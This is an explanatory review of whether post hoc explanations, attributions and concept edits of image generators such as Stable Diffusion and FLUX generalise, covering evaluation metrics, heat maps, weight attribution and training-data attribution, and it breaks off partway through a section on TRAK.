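# Do explanations and edits of trained image generators generalise?

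## What counts as a post hoc explanation or edit, and when does it generalise?

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Its developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images, which produces billions of unlabelled numerical weights. Nobody can read the weights and find where the system stores "lemon" or "in the style of Monet". A painter may still want to know whether a suspiciously familiar picture draws on her work. A company may want its generator to stop drawing a trademarked character, or to draw the current holder of an office instead of the last one, without paying for a second training run.

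Post hoc methods explain or edit an image generator after it has been trained. Many work well on their inventors' published examples. Whether they still work when the user's wording, the random start or the model changes depends a good deal on where in the generator they intervene.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open model from 2022 that still appears in new studies. Given the prompt "a lime on a wooden table", its text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a vector for each. The encoder always returns 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, using padding to fill the unused positions, and together these vectors form the prompt embedding. Each token's vector includes information from the tokens before it, so the vector for "table" contains some information about the lime.

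Then comes noise. The seed, a number that the user can set or leave to chance, fixes a grid of random values, and the same seed with the same prompt and settings gives the same picture again. A diffusion model gets from noise to picture by undoing, step by step, a corruption that its developers applied to the training pictures. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, a systematic review of 81 studies, write that corruption as

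x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is a training picture, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t sets how much of the picture remains at step t, shrinking towards zero as t grows. The network receives x_t, the step number and the prompt embedding, and predicts ε. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it, for tens or sometimes hundreds of steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed grid of 64 by 64 positions, and a decoder turns the final grid into pixels.

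The prompt influences the image through cross-attention. Each cross-attention layer computes a query vector q for every image position, and a key k and a value v for every prompt vector. For each position, the layer compares q with all the keys, converts the results into weights that sum to one (a softmax over q·k/√d, where d is the dimension of q and k), and outputs the weighted sum of the values. At positions where the fruit is forming, one would expect a large weight on "lime". Much post hoc work targets cross-attention because its weights make natural heat maps and the matrices that produce keys and values are an obvious place to change what a word stands for.

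Guidance and the order of denoising also matter for edits. Most systems run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference: prediction = ε_without + w · (ε_with − ε_without). A change to the prompt's influence therefore grows with the guidance weight w, which the user sets. In their review, Lakhani and colleagues credit Choi and colleagues (2022) with the finding that denoising proceeds from coarse to fine. Later studies in the review place layout in the early steps and texture in the late ones.

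### Four kinds of generator

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net. It shrinks the image grid in stages to a narrow middle, the bottleneck, and then expands it again. Skip connections carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the expanding half. Much of the older literature looks for concepts in the bottleneck.

A diffusion transformer has no bottleneck. It cuts the grid into patches and passes them as a sequence through a stack of similar layers. Stable Diffusion moved to this design with version 3 in March 2024. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version also combines several text encoders and uses rectified flow, in which the network learns a direction that leads from noise to picture along a nearly straight path. Many recent diffusion transformers put the prompt tokens and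 the image patches into one sequence. Text and image then exchange information in shared attention layers, which leaves no separate cross-attention layer to inspect or rewrite. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 has such a "single-stream" transformer. According to InfoCity's *Alibaba выпустила ИИ-модель Qwen-Image-2.1 для генерации и редактирования изображений* (2026), the transformer has 32 layers and 7 billion parameters, and its text encoder is Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model.

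Visual autoregressive models predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word, and have no noise trajectory. Some first predict a coarse version of the whole image, then finer ones. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are older, produce an image in a single pass from one random vector. They are trained alongside a second network that learns to distinguish their output from real photographs.

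These differences affect whether a method can be reused. For example, an edit that changes the bottleneck between denoising steps 10 and 20 can't be applied as described to a GAN, which has neither that bottleneck nor denoising steps, or to a diffusion transformer, which has the steps but not the bottleneck.

### Explaining, editing and steering after training

A method is post hoc if someone applies it to a generator after training, to explain it or to change what it does. Interpretability is intrinsic if the developers built it into the architecture or the training objective from the start, for example with a concept bottleneck, a layer whose units stand for named concepts and through which all generation must pass. (That layer has nothing to do with the bottleneck of a U-Net.)

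Most work is post hoc. Lakhani and colleagues count 65 post hoc studies and 17 intrinsic ones, which add up to one more than their stated total of 81. The figure of 17 overstates how many generators were designed to be understood, because the intrinsic group includes mathematical analyses of ordinary diffusion models, such as Raya and Ambrogioni's work on phase transitions during sampling. Yet the review classes a concept-bottleneck generator by Ismail and colleagues as post hoc.

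Post hoc methods fall into three families according to what they produce. The first, attribution, assigns credit for an output to prompt words, model components or training examples. For a picture of a lime, a heat map may show which positions in the image drew on the word "lime". A layer may receive credit if switching it off makes the lime disappear, and training photographs may receive credit if the picture would have come out differently without them. This last claim is hard to check because the direct test is to retrain the model without those photographs, which Lin and colleagues call infeasible at this scale.

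Concept edits change the model's weights. Some methods continue training on a few chosen examples, while others compute the new weights in closed form, by solving an equation. An edit meant to stop the model from producing a concept at all is called concept erasure.

Steering changes a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes while generating an image, but leaves its weights alone. The simplest version records the average activations for prompts about lemons and for prompts about limes, takes the difference v, and adds it during generation, so an activation h becomes h + α·v, where α sets the strength. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features, supply many such directions. Steering and editing overlap. For example, Gandikota and colleagues train small additional weight matrices whose strength the user adjusts with a slider,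 as in steering, but the slider changes the weights.

An edit can work even if the explanation that suggested it is wrong, and a correct explanation may not show how to make an edit. Generalising therefore means something slightly different for attribution, where the explanation has to predict what will happen in cases that were not examined to produce it.

### Six tests, and a lime that turns into a lemon

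Suppose an editor changes a generator's weights so that the prompt "a lime" produces a picture of a lemon, which is easy to check by eye. The edit works on the prompt it was made for, and this is called efficacy. That success doesn't show how the edit affects images generated from other prompts.

The first test is whether the edit carries over to new wordings, a property called generality. "Two limes in a bowl" and "a wedge of lime on the rim of a glass" should now show lemon too. But if the editor changed only what the image positions read from the token "lime", then "the small green citrus fruit in a mojito" will still produce a lime, because the prompt doesn't contain that word and the model still has the concept.

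The same edit may, however, work well on new seeds. A change to the token's keys and values applies whatever the starting noise, so ten or a thousand seeds may all give lemons. An edit tuned by hand on four attractive pictures may fail on new seeds, because one seed leads to a close-up and another to a market stall with fruit in the distance, and a change that is enough for the close-up can leave the fruit on the stall green. An edit that succeeds on every seed can also reduce variety, if every seed now gives the same lemon.

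An edit has specificity if it leaves the results of unrelated prompts unchanged. An edit to limes, for example, should not alter lemons or bicycles. Other cases are less clear. It is debatable whether a key lime pie should change, while a lime-green sofa, lime plaster and the lime trees of a Berlin avenue, which are lindens, probably should not. The editor has to decide these cases before testing, because metrics can't resolve them. Specificity also conflicts with the test of wordings. An edit widened until it affects "small green citrus fruit" is likely to affect unripe lemons and green mandarins as well.

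A fourth test varies the strength of the intervention or the denoising steps at which it acts, because an edit that looks clean at one setting may not at another. At half strength the fruit may come out as a yellowish lime, and at double strength the table may turn yellow too. If the intervention acts only in late steps, when the layout and much of the shape are already settled, the fruit will probably have the colour of a lemon but the shape of a lime.

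The fifth is later training. The owner of the edited model may fine-tune it on a bar's cocktail photographs and unintentionally make it generate limes again. Later training can also make explanations less faithful. Lakhani and colleagues cite work by Dombrowski and colleagues in which fine-tuning for better performance reduced the fidelity of attributions.

The last test is whether an explanation or edit transfers to another model, which depends on what is being transferred. Changed weights fit only a model of the same shape. A direction in activation space may still work in a fine-tuned version of the original model, or in a distilled model trained to imitate it in fewer steps. Only the method can carry over to a generator with a different architecture, and researchers have to rerun it there to see whether it works. Success on a closely related model is weak evidence of success on an unrelated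 one.

These results can differ. The lime edit could work across seeds and on bicycles, but fail on paraphrases and disappear after a few hours of fine-tuning. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these conditions the experiment varied.

### What the automatic scores measure

Nobody can look at a hundred thousand pictures, so researchers rely on automatic scores. Four of them recur.

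CLIP is a model that maps images and texts into one vector space, and the CLIP score is the similarity between the picture's vector and the prompt's vector. The score is higher when the picture matches the prompt, which makes it the wrong measure for the lime edit, because a successful edit draws something that the prompt does not mention. Many generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, also use a CLIP text encoder, so the score and the generator may share weaknesses.

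In *DreamReader*, a toolkit for studying text-to-image models, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment in adding spectacles to images from SDXL-Turbo, a distilled U-Net model. They trained a steering method on about a thousand paired prompts, with and without spectacles, and applied it to the cross-attention activations in the shrinking, middle or expanding part of the network. For "photo of Jack Sparrow", they judged that steering the expanding part worked best. That version had the lowest CLIP score, 0.246, against 0.321 for the unedited picture and 0.327 for steering the middle, so choosing by CLIP score would have selected a worse edit. For "photo of Simba", steering the shrinking part worked, so the right place to intervene changed with the prompt. They report that some other cases remained difficult.

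FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector of features, one summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance Σ, and the distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike. Because the score describes whole sets, a generator that has lost one concept among thousands can still have an excellent FID, and the estimate is unreliable when there are few images. What FID measures also depends on the comparison set. Against real photographs, it measures quality. Against the model's own unedited output, as in the spectacles experiment, it measures how much the edit changed, which is intended on lime prompts but is damage on bicycle prompts. FID can be misleading even as a measure of quality. Lakhani and colleagues describe a result by Kim and colleagues (2024)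 in which more sampling steps improved the FID of latent diffusion models, while the frequencies of particular attributes drifted further from those in the training data.

LPIPS compares two images, usually generated from the same seed before and after an edit. It measures the distance between their features in a neural network, roughly position by position, so identical images score zero. A low value is desirable on unrelated prompts, but on the target prompt it may only mean that the edit did nothing. LPIPS also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, so a lime that moved to the left of the table and a lime that became a lemon can score the same. In the spectacles experiment, the best edit of Jack Sparrow has the highest LPIPS as well as the highest FID.

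Classifier accuracy seems the most direct of the four: a trained classifier labels the pictures, and one counts how many it labels "lemon", or how many it still labels "lime". But a classifier with a fixed list of labels must choose one of them, so it may well count a yellow fruit with the shape and skin of a lime as a lemon. It also misses a loss of variety, such as every seed now giving the same fruit. Other scores measure variety, such as the image retrieval score of Dombrowski and colleagues, which counts how many real images one can retrieve using generated ones as queries. The review reports that, by this measure, current diffusion models capture at most 77 per cent of the diversity in their training data.

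The scores are still useful despite these weaknesses. A sensible evaluation reports separate scores for target, related and unrelated prompts, specifies which direction each should move, and includes enough images for readers to check the results. Lakhani and colleagues found no standard protocol of this kind, and found that the field still relied heavily on FID and the similar inception score.

### Which models the evidence comes from

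Nearly all these methods need to read or change the generator's attention weights, activations, gradients or parameters. Researchers therefore use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. With a closed model, outsiders can only send prompts and look at the resulting images, so they can test different wordings but can't edit the model.

The closed models are also stronger. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* gives early AI Arena leaderboard scores of 1228 for the open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1, 1260 for Google's Nano Banana 2, 1276 for Muse Image and 1423 for OpenAI's leading image model. Only OpenAI can test what post hoc methods would do inside its model.

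Two families of open models stood out in late 2026. One was FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, which lists FLUX 3 Image Klein, FLUX.2 dev and FLUX.2 klein as its open-weight image models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the 15 October announcement of the newest model, reports that it ranked ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1 and Krea 2 in the company's internal tests. FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion parameters and Krea 2 has 12.9 billion. The release includes a base version, which NVIDIA timed at 50 steps, and a distilled version, which it timed at 16, so researchers can use the pair to check whether an edit survives distillation.

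Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Image-2.1 in September, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). The team's first Qwen-Image was a different model, a diffusion transformer with 20 billion parameters, according to the team's Hugging Face page. Although the two models share a name and a developer, edited weights from one will not fit the other.

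Most published evidence concerns older models than these. The review's chart of architectures has 35 entries for Stable Diffusion with a U-Net and four for diffusion transformers. That proportion has probably shifted since the review's searches ended in March 2025, but the problem lies in the methods as much as in the date. Lakhani and colleagues describe a "tight coupling" between architecture and interpretability strategy, and they found no robust way to transfer a map of concepts from one model to another. Lin and colleagues, who came from the study of language models, similarly report that how cross-attention works in diffusion transformers was an open question, and that control through sparse autoencoders still needed validation on the latest diffusion models.

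A year later, Prakash and colleagues reach a similar verdict, calling existing methods "fragmented and architecture-specific". They attribute this to the structure of diffusion systems, which chain together a text encoder, repeated denoising, guidance and a decoder. There are far more places and moments to intervene than in a language model, and most tools cover only one. DreamReader is meant to remedy this with a common interface for locating concepts, steering, training sparse autoencoders and "stitching", which means learning a map from one model's activations to another's. Prakash and colleagues describe the interface as model-agnostic, but their demonstrations are narrower. Besides the spectacles on SDXL-Turbo, they mapped a steering direction from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 into its own base model, so the two models were very closely related. Support for FLUX-style models was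 still planned as future work.

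## Do heat maps, component scores and verbal read-outs show what produced an image?

Suppose a value inside a generator rises whenever a tree appears in the picture. That value may help to draw the tree, or it may be a by-product that could be changed without affecting the tree. Attribution helps with a new prompt only if the credited part helps produce the image. Recording the generator as it runs can't show whether it does, so someone has to change the part and look at the picture again.

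### Switching units off and on

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built *GAN Dissection* around this distinction. They studied Progressive GANs that each generate one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. Most of their experiments used a layer with 512 units, each of which outputs a coarse grid of activations that corresponds to regions of the image.

They measured correlation before testing for causation. For every unit, they enlarged the grid to the size of the image, marked the positions where its values exceeded a threshold, and compared the marked area with the area that a separate segmentation network labelled as, say, "table". They scored the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both regions cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of different colours, materials and shapes with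 an IoU of 0.34.

To test cause, they forced a set of units to zero (ablation) or to a fixed value typical of the object (insertion). The average causal effect of the set is

δ = E[s(x_inserted)] − E[s(x_ablated)]

where s is the amount of the object that the segmentation network finds in the image. Most objects depended on several units, so they used optimisation to search for sets with a large effect.

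In conference rooms, switching off 20 of the 512 units removed most people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Doing the same for tables and chairs made them smaller and sparser but rarely removed them. Windows in bedrooms were about as hard to remove as chairs in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that the generator has not learned to produce these rooms without them, since conference rooms consist largely of chairs and bedrooms nearly always have a window.

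Insertion depended on the surroundings too. The same 20 door units added doors to churches where there were bricks or a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. The added doors suited the building in size and style. These units therefore cause doors in this generator only at some positions, and a list of units without the positions would often lead to wrong predictions.

Bau and colleagues also ran a control that later work often lacks. Switching off 20 units that seemed to cause visual glitches improved FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Unit labels can easily fail to generalise. People who looked at the 20 images that most activated one living-room unit called it a sofa unit, but the automatic comparison labelled it "ceiling" over a sample of 1,000 images.

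### Heat maps from cross-attention

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, wanted to know which parts of an image each prompt word influences in Stable Diffusion 2.0. They considered changing the input slightly and comparing the pictures, but in pilot runs even minor changes produced very different images. They turned instead to the attention weights that the network computes anyway. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), makes a map for a word as follows:

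1. During generation, record the cross-attention weight between the word and every image position, at each denoising step and in every layer. Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, and DAAM records them all.
2. Enlarge every grid of weights to the size of the image, because the deeper layers of the U-Net work on coarser grids.
3. Add the grids together. The sum D(x, y) is the heat map.
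4. For a sharp outline, keep only the positions where D(x, y) is at least τ times its maximum. A τ of 0.4 worked best.

Newer work refines this method but still interprets the same attention weights. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses scores for how strongly each head responds to a visual concept, whereas DAAM treats all heads alike. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the denoising steps separate, so a user can follow how two words compete for the same area.

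Diffusion transformers need a different approach. They update the prompt's vectors from layer to layer along with the image, so a map for a word outside the prompt would require adding that word, which would change the picture. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, get round this with extra tokens that read from the image without affecting it. The user names some concepts, such as "dragon" and "sky", and a text encoder turns each into a vector. At every layer, the concept vectors pass through the same matrices that the model applies to prompt tokens. They attend to the image patches and to one another, while the patches and the prompt ignore them. The map for a layer then comes from the similarity between the attention outputs of the patches, o_x, and those of the concepts, o_c:

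map = softmax(o_x · o_c)

The last step averages the maps over the layers, which in the diffusion transformer Flux means 18 layers. Helbling and colleagues found that comparing outputs gave sharper maps than the usual attention weights. The published method uses layers that keep text and image in separate streams, so it doesn't cover a single-stream transformer such as the one in Qwen-Image-2.1.

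### What an accurate outline leaves open

Both teams scored their maps by how well the highlighted area fits the outline of the object. Tang and colleagues generated 100 images from ordinary captions and 100 from captions whose nouns they had randomly swapped, and outlined the objects by hand. DAAM's maps were almost as accurate on the swapped captions, with a mean intersection over union (IoU) of 58.3%, as on the ordinary ones, with 60.7%. Marking the whole image scored about 20%, and CLIPSeg, a network trained for segmentation, about 71%. Human raters also judged maps, including those for words that have no outline, such as "running". They rated maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

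Helbling and colleagues tested ConceptAttention on existing test sets, including ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 images from 445 categories. They report that it outperformed eleven other methods on that set and on single-object images from PascalVOC.

A map can outline an object accurately without showing that a word in the prompt caused it. On ImageNet-Segmentation, DAAM, running on the U-Net model SDXL, had a mean IoU of 64.6, while attention maps from DINO reached 69.4. DINO is a vision network that takes no text and generates no images, so its maps can't show which word produced anything. The test images are also real-world pictures, which no prompt produced. ConceptAttention is designed so that its concept tokens can't influence the image. Its maps show where the model represents a dragon, but they can't show that the word "dragon" put it there.

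The words DAAM maps do affect the image, but its maps show only the attention weights and leave out the value vectors that the image positions receive. Those vectors also carry traces of earlier words, so a position with a high attention weight on "table" may be receiving information about an earlier word, "lime".

Tang and colleagues started from the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", froze all the cross-attention maps, and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden". The shed changed along with the shovel, becoming grey or wooden. The heat map for "rusty" had covered much of the image, so in this case it matched the area affected by changing the word. A segmentation test would still penalise the map for extending beyond the shovel. The experiment also doesn't establish how the change reached the shed. Since "shed" comes after the adjective, its own vector may contain some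 of "wooden", which could have made the walls wooden. Tang and colleagues tried three prompts of this kind and judged most of the results by eye.

The attention weights do affect layout. Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method from 2022, changes the attention maps to preserve a picture's composition when the text changes. DAAM maps can also help predict failures. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images from prompts that name two objects, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", and measured how much the two objects' maps overlapped. Both objects appeared in 72 to 78 per cent of images when the maps overlapped little, but in only 10 to 36 per cent when they overlapped a lot. Overlap can therefore be used as a warning sign on new prompts, whether or not it causes the failure.

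Two simple checks would help show how much a map depends on what the model has learned. One is to scramble the network's weights. If the map still outlines the object, its shape comes from the image or the architecture. The other is to pair an image with a word from someone else's prompt and see whether the map gets worse. Tang and colleagues did not run this second check. They swapped nouns in captions but generated a new image from each altered caption, so words and pictures still matched. Their segmentation test and ratings did not include a scrambled network, and nor did the segmentation benchmark of Helbling and colleagues. The checks seem worth running because, in ordinary captions, the thresholded DAAM maps of two unrelated words overlapped with a mean IoU of 47.5, so a good part of any map may have little to do with its particular word. Tang and colleagues concede that different maps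 could explain the same word, and say that their ratings were meant to establish plausibility.

### Scoring single weights

Component attribution comes closer to the causal test of *GAN Dissection*, because its scores estimate what would happen if a part were missing. Earlier studies of diffusion models used causal tracing to look for whole layers that store a concept. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) instead attributes concepts to individual weights, using a method called CAD.

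Let J be a number that measures how well the model generates a concept. One could switch off random subsets of weights many times and fit a linear formula that predicts J from which weights are on. Shah and colleagues, who introduced this approach, needed 100,000 such runs to explain a single prediction of an image classifier, and diffusion models are much slower to run. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the contribution of weight w_i directly:

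α_i ≈ w_i · ∂J/∂w_i

Each score is the weight times the rate at which J changes with it, and one forward and one backward pass give the scores for all weights. The estimate assumes that J changes at a constant rate as the weight shrinks to zero. In a thousand tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each removing a small random set of weights, the predicted changes correlated well with the actual ones. Random sets are probably an easier case than the highest-scoring weights, which the method goes on to remove.

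A weight with a positive score supports the concept, and one with a negative score suppresses it. For the positive weights, J is the squared difference between the model's noise prediction with the concept as prompt and its prediction with an empty prompt. If J falls to zero, the prompt no longer influences the prediction. For the negative weights, J is the training loss on a few real images of the concept, with the sign reversed. Because the positive and negative weights are scored by different measures, they do not form a single ranking.

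CAD-Erase sets the top positive weights to zero. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to ten kinds of object, one at a time, removed 0.1 per cent of the weights each time, and had a classifier label 500 images per class. These are the average percentages of images in which the classifier recognised the requested object, depending on where in the U-Net the removed weights were:

| Weights removed from | Target object | The other nine objects |
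|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original model) | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| Self-attention | 5.3 | 58.0 |
| Cross-attention | 25.4 | 42.3 |
| Residual connections | 19.0 | 20.9 |

In the feed-forward layers, the result is close to what Nguyen and colleagues had hypothesised: a concept is stored in a small number of weights, and removing them leaves other concepts alone. However, erasing garbage trucks lowered the accuracy on the other objects from 77.4 to 63.7 per cent, and removing Rembrandt's style could affect Caravaggio's. Nguyen and colleagues accept that some weights serve several concepts.

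The same study also ran UCE, an editing method that rewrites cross-attention weights instead of deleting them. UCE brought the ten targets down to about 3 per cent on average and left the other objects at 78.9. The table therefore does not establish that cross-attention has little to do with particular objects. A part can look unimportant or too entangled to edit under one intervention and still be a good place to apply another. Successful erasure shows that the removed weights mattered, but not that the concept was stored only there.

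CAD-Amplify removes the most negative weights. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this raised the share of images with a recognisable cassette player from 7.2 to 27.6 per cent, and with a recognisable chain saw from 69.0 to 98.2 per cent. Across the five objects tested, accuracy on other classes fell by about four percentage points at most. Nguyen and colleagues also tried enlarging negative weights, which should suppress a concept. Multiplying them by 1.5 left the target as recognisable as before. Doubling them reduced accuracy on the target to 3.5 per cent, and tripling them also reduced accuracy on the other objects, to 35.8 per cent.

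The method also works on other models, though less evenly. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 it erased most objects but left churches at 38.0 per cent, and amplification raised cassette players only from 15.6 to 18.6 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues also erased nudity and ran an automatic detector on images generated from a benchmark of risky prompts. Detections fell by 95 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 64 per cent on 2.1, 87 per cent on SDXL and 69 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the share of weights removed differed. Each model also needed its own scores. The erasure results include comparisons with rival methods, but not with removing an equal number of randomly chosen weights, the control Bau and colleagues used for their glitches.

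### Asking questions about activations

A list of scored weights means little to most people. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about an image from the generator's activations while the image is still forming. They call the model a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO).

The generator is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and the reader is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. At a chosen denoising step, one of the generator's 24 blocks produces 1,024 activation vectors, one for each image patch. A small convolutional network condenses them into 64 vectors, which replace 64 placeholder tokens in front of the question. Training adjusts this network and some matrices added to Llama, but not the generator. Yamamoto and colleagues trained separate readers for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28.

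The training data came from 500,000 prompts, with one image each and about 2.5 million questions and answers in total. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the questions and answers from the prompts and the finished images. Some questions are about what the prompt states, and others are about details it leaves open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt is just "capital letter a". A filter discarded questions whose answers the model could guess without seeing anything.

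The test used 6,000 questions and 1,000 new prompts from the same kinds of source. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at step 6, when the picture is still blurred, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge.

| What the answering model received | Details stated in the prompt | Details left open |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Activations shuffled between questions | 22.2 | 37.5 |
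| The unfinished picture (a separate vision-language model) | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| The matching activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

Shuffling the activations is a version of the mismatch check described above for heat maps. DAO passes, because its answers depend on the activations of the particular image. But more than a third of the open details could still be guessed from the question, so the matching activations add about 30 points. On details stated in the prompt, a language model that read only the prompt scored roughly 80 to 90 per cent, far more than DAO. The open details are therefore better evidence, and on those DAO also beat a vision-language model that had both the prompt and the unfinished picture. The original judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, had also written the training answers, but it agreed with Gemini on more than 90 per cent of DAO's answers. No humans checked the judgements.

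Yamamoto and colleagues report no run on a generator with scrambled weights. Such a run would be informative because even an untrained network's activations carry traces of the prompt and the starting noise, and a well-trained reader might pick up some of them. Their results also cover only one generator and one training run for each step. Readers were less accurate on steps far from the one they had been trained on.

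Reading a detail from the activations doesn't show that the generator uses it. A low score may mean that the information is missing or that the reader can't extract it. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore added two interventions. In one, they trained small additional matrices in the generator until the reader gave a desired answer, for example that the picture is a pencil sketch. They compared this with Concept Sliders, which train similar matrices from contrasting text prompts. They tested eight attributes on 32 new prompts each and capped the average change in the images, measured by DreamSim, a perceptual distance. Under the tightest cap, 0.3, steering through the reader succeeded in 41 per cent of images and Concept Sliders in 17 per cent. At 0.5, the figures were 81 and 76 per cent.

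The large gap under the tight cap deserves some caution. Yamamoto and colleagues tried six strengths for their own method but only four for Concept Sliders, each double the last, so they may have missed a slider setting just below the cap. They also chose the strengths on the same 32 prompts they used for scoring. Even under the tightest cap, Concept Sliders did better at producing a minimal composition, by 44 per cent to 31.

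The other intervention is closer to *GAN Dissection*. Yamamoto and colleagues took pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door, and used gradients through the reader to score 1,375 attention and feed-forward components of the generator. They then replaced the outputs of the top-scoring components in one run with the same components' outputs from the other run. Swapping the top four components changed the attribute in 56 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent for four random components of the same kinds. With 32 components, the rates were 86 per cent for the top-scoring ones and 13 per cent for random ones.

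Some of the top components, especially the feed-forward layer of the first block, scored highly for every attribute, so a successful swap might only mean that these parts matter for any image. To test this, Yamamoto and colleagues steered just eight components at a time and used the components found for a different attribute as an additional control. The components found for the intended attribute produced the intended change in 34 per cent of images, compared with 17 per cent for those found for the other attribute and 8 per cent for random ones. Results varied by attribute, with the right components turning 60 per cent of images into oil paintings but making a dry subject wet in only 12 per cent.

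## Can a generated image be traced to the training pictures behind it?

Researchers can test whether a component of a generator matters by changing it and running the generator again. The equivalent test for a training picture is to retrain the generator without it, which takes a lot of computation. Training-data attribution tries to predict, without retraining, how a generated image would change if the developers had left certain pictures out of the training set.

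For a generator θ trained on a set S, let f be some measurement of how the generator treats an image x. The effect of training picture i is then

τ_i = f(x, θ trained on S) − f(x, θ trained on S without i)

Comparing an image before and after a model is retrained without certain pictures only makes sense if retraining alone leaves the image roughly as it was. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, found that two diffusion models trained on the same data tend to produce similar images from the same seed. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, report that this still holds when some training pictures are removed at random. So if removing particular pictures changes an image a lot, those pictures probably mattered.

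### Why a lookalike may not be a cause

Searching the training set for pictures that resemble the output does not reliably show which ones influenced it. A generator trained on ten thousand pictures of lemons may produce the same lemon without the closest match, because the other pictures contain the same information. The background may have come from a picture with no lemon in it.

A training picture that resembles a generated image can have a negative attribution score, meaning that it counts against that image. Georgiev and colleagues tracked how a small model generated a picture of a horse after training on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. The steps count down from 1,000, and the chance that the unfinished image would end up as a horse rose steeply between steps 650 and 500. From about step 575, the training pictures with the highest attribution scores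 showed horses. After about step 500, the pictures with the most negative scores also showed horses. By then it was settled that the image would show a horse, and the suggested explanation is that these pictures favoured a different horse, for example one of another colour. This is one example, and it relies on the attribution scores being right, which needs to be tested separately.

### Checking scores against retrained models

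The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues used in their 2023 work on the attribution method TRAK. It works as follows:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, typically half of it each time, and train a model on each.
2. For the image x, measure an output F of every model. For diffusion models this is usually the training loss, the error in predicting noise that the tester has added to x.
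3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of its members. The sum is the method's prediction for that model.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the M sums and the M measured outputs.

Suppose the training set has four pictures, and a method gives them these scores for a generated lime: lime 5, lemon 2, green bottle 1, bicycle −1. To keep the signs simple, let F here be a number that rises as the model gets better at reproducing the generated lime.

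| Pictures in the subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured F | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lime, lemon | 7 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Lime, bottle | 6 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Lemon, bicycle | 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Bottle, bicycle | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

The ranks differ by one in two rows, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 6 · 2 / (4 · (4² − 1)) = 0.8. Papers would report this as an LDS of 80 per cent. If the method had given the lime a score of 500 instead of 5, the ranks and the LDS would be the same. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that the scores are in the right proportion to one another, which matters to anyone who wants to use them to divide up a payment.

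The test requires training many models. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up with three models trained on each of 64 subsets, or 192 training runs for one small dataset.

### Estimating influence from gradients

TRAK avoids retraining by treating the network as if its output depended linearly on its weights, at least near their trained values. Removing a picture changes the weights a little, and the change in weights changes the output. TRAK estimates both from gradients, which give the direction in weight space that changes an output fastest. Since a gradient has as many entries as the network has weights, TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix P to shorten it:

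φ(x) = Pᵀ ∇_θ F(x)

In its simplest form, the score of training picture i for image x is

τ_i = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x_i)

where Φ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training pictures. A picture scores highly if it pushed the weights in directions that matter for x. The inverse matrix discounts directions that most training pictures have in common.

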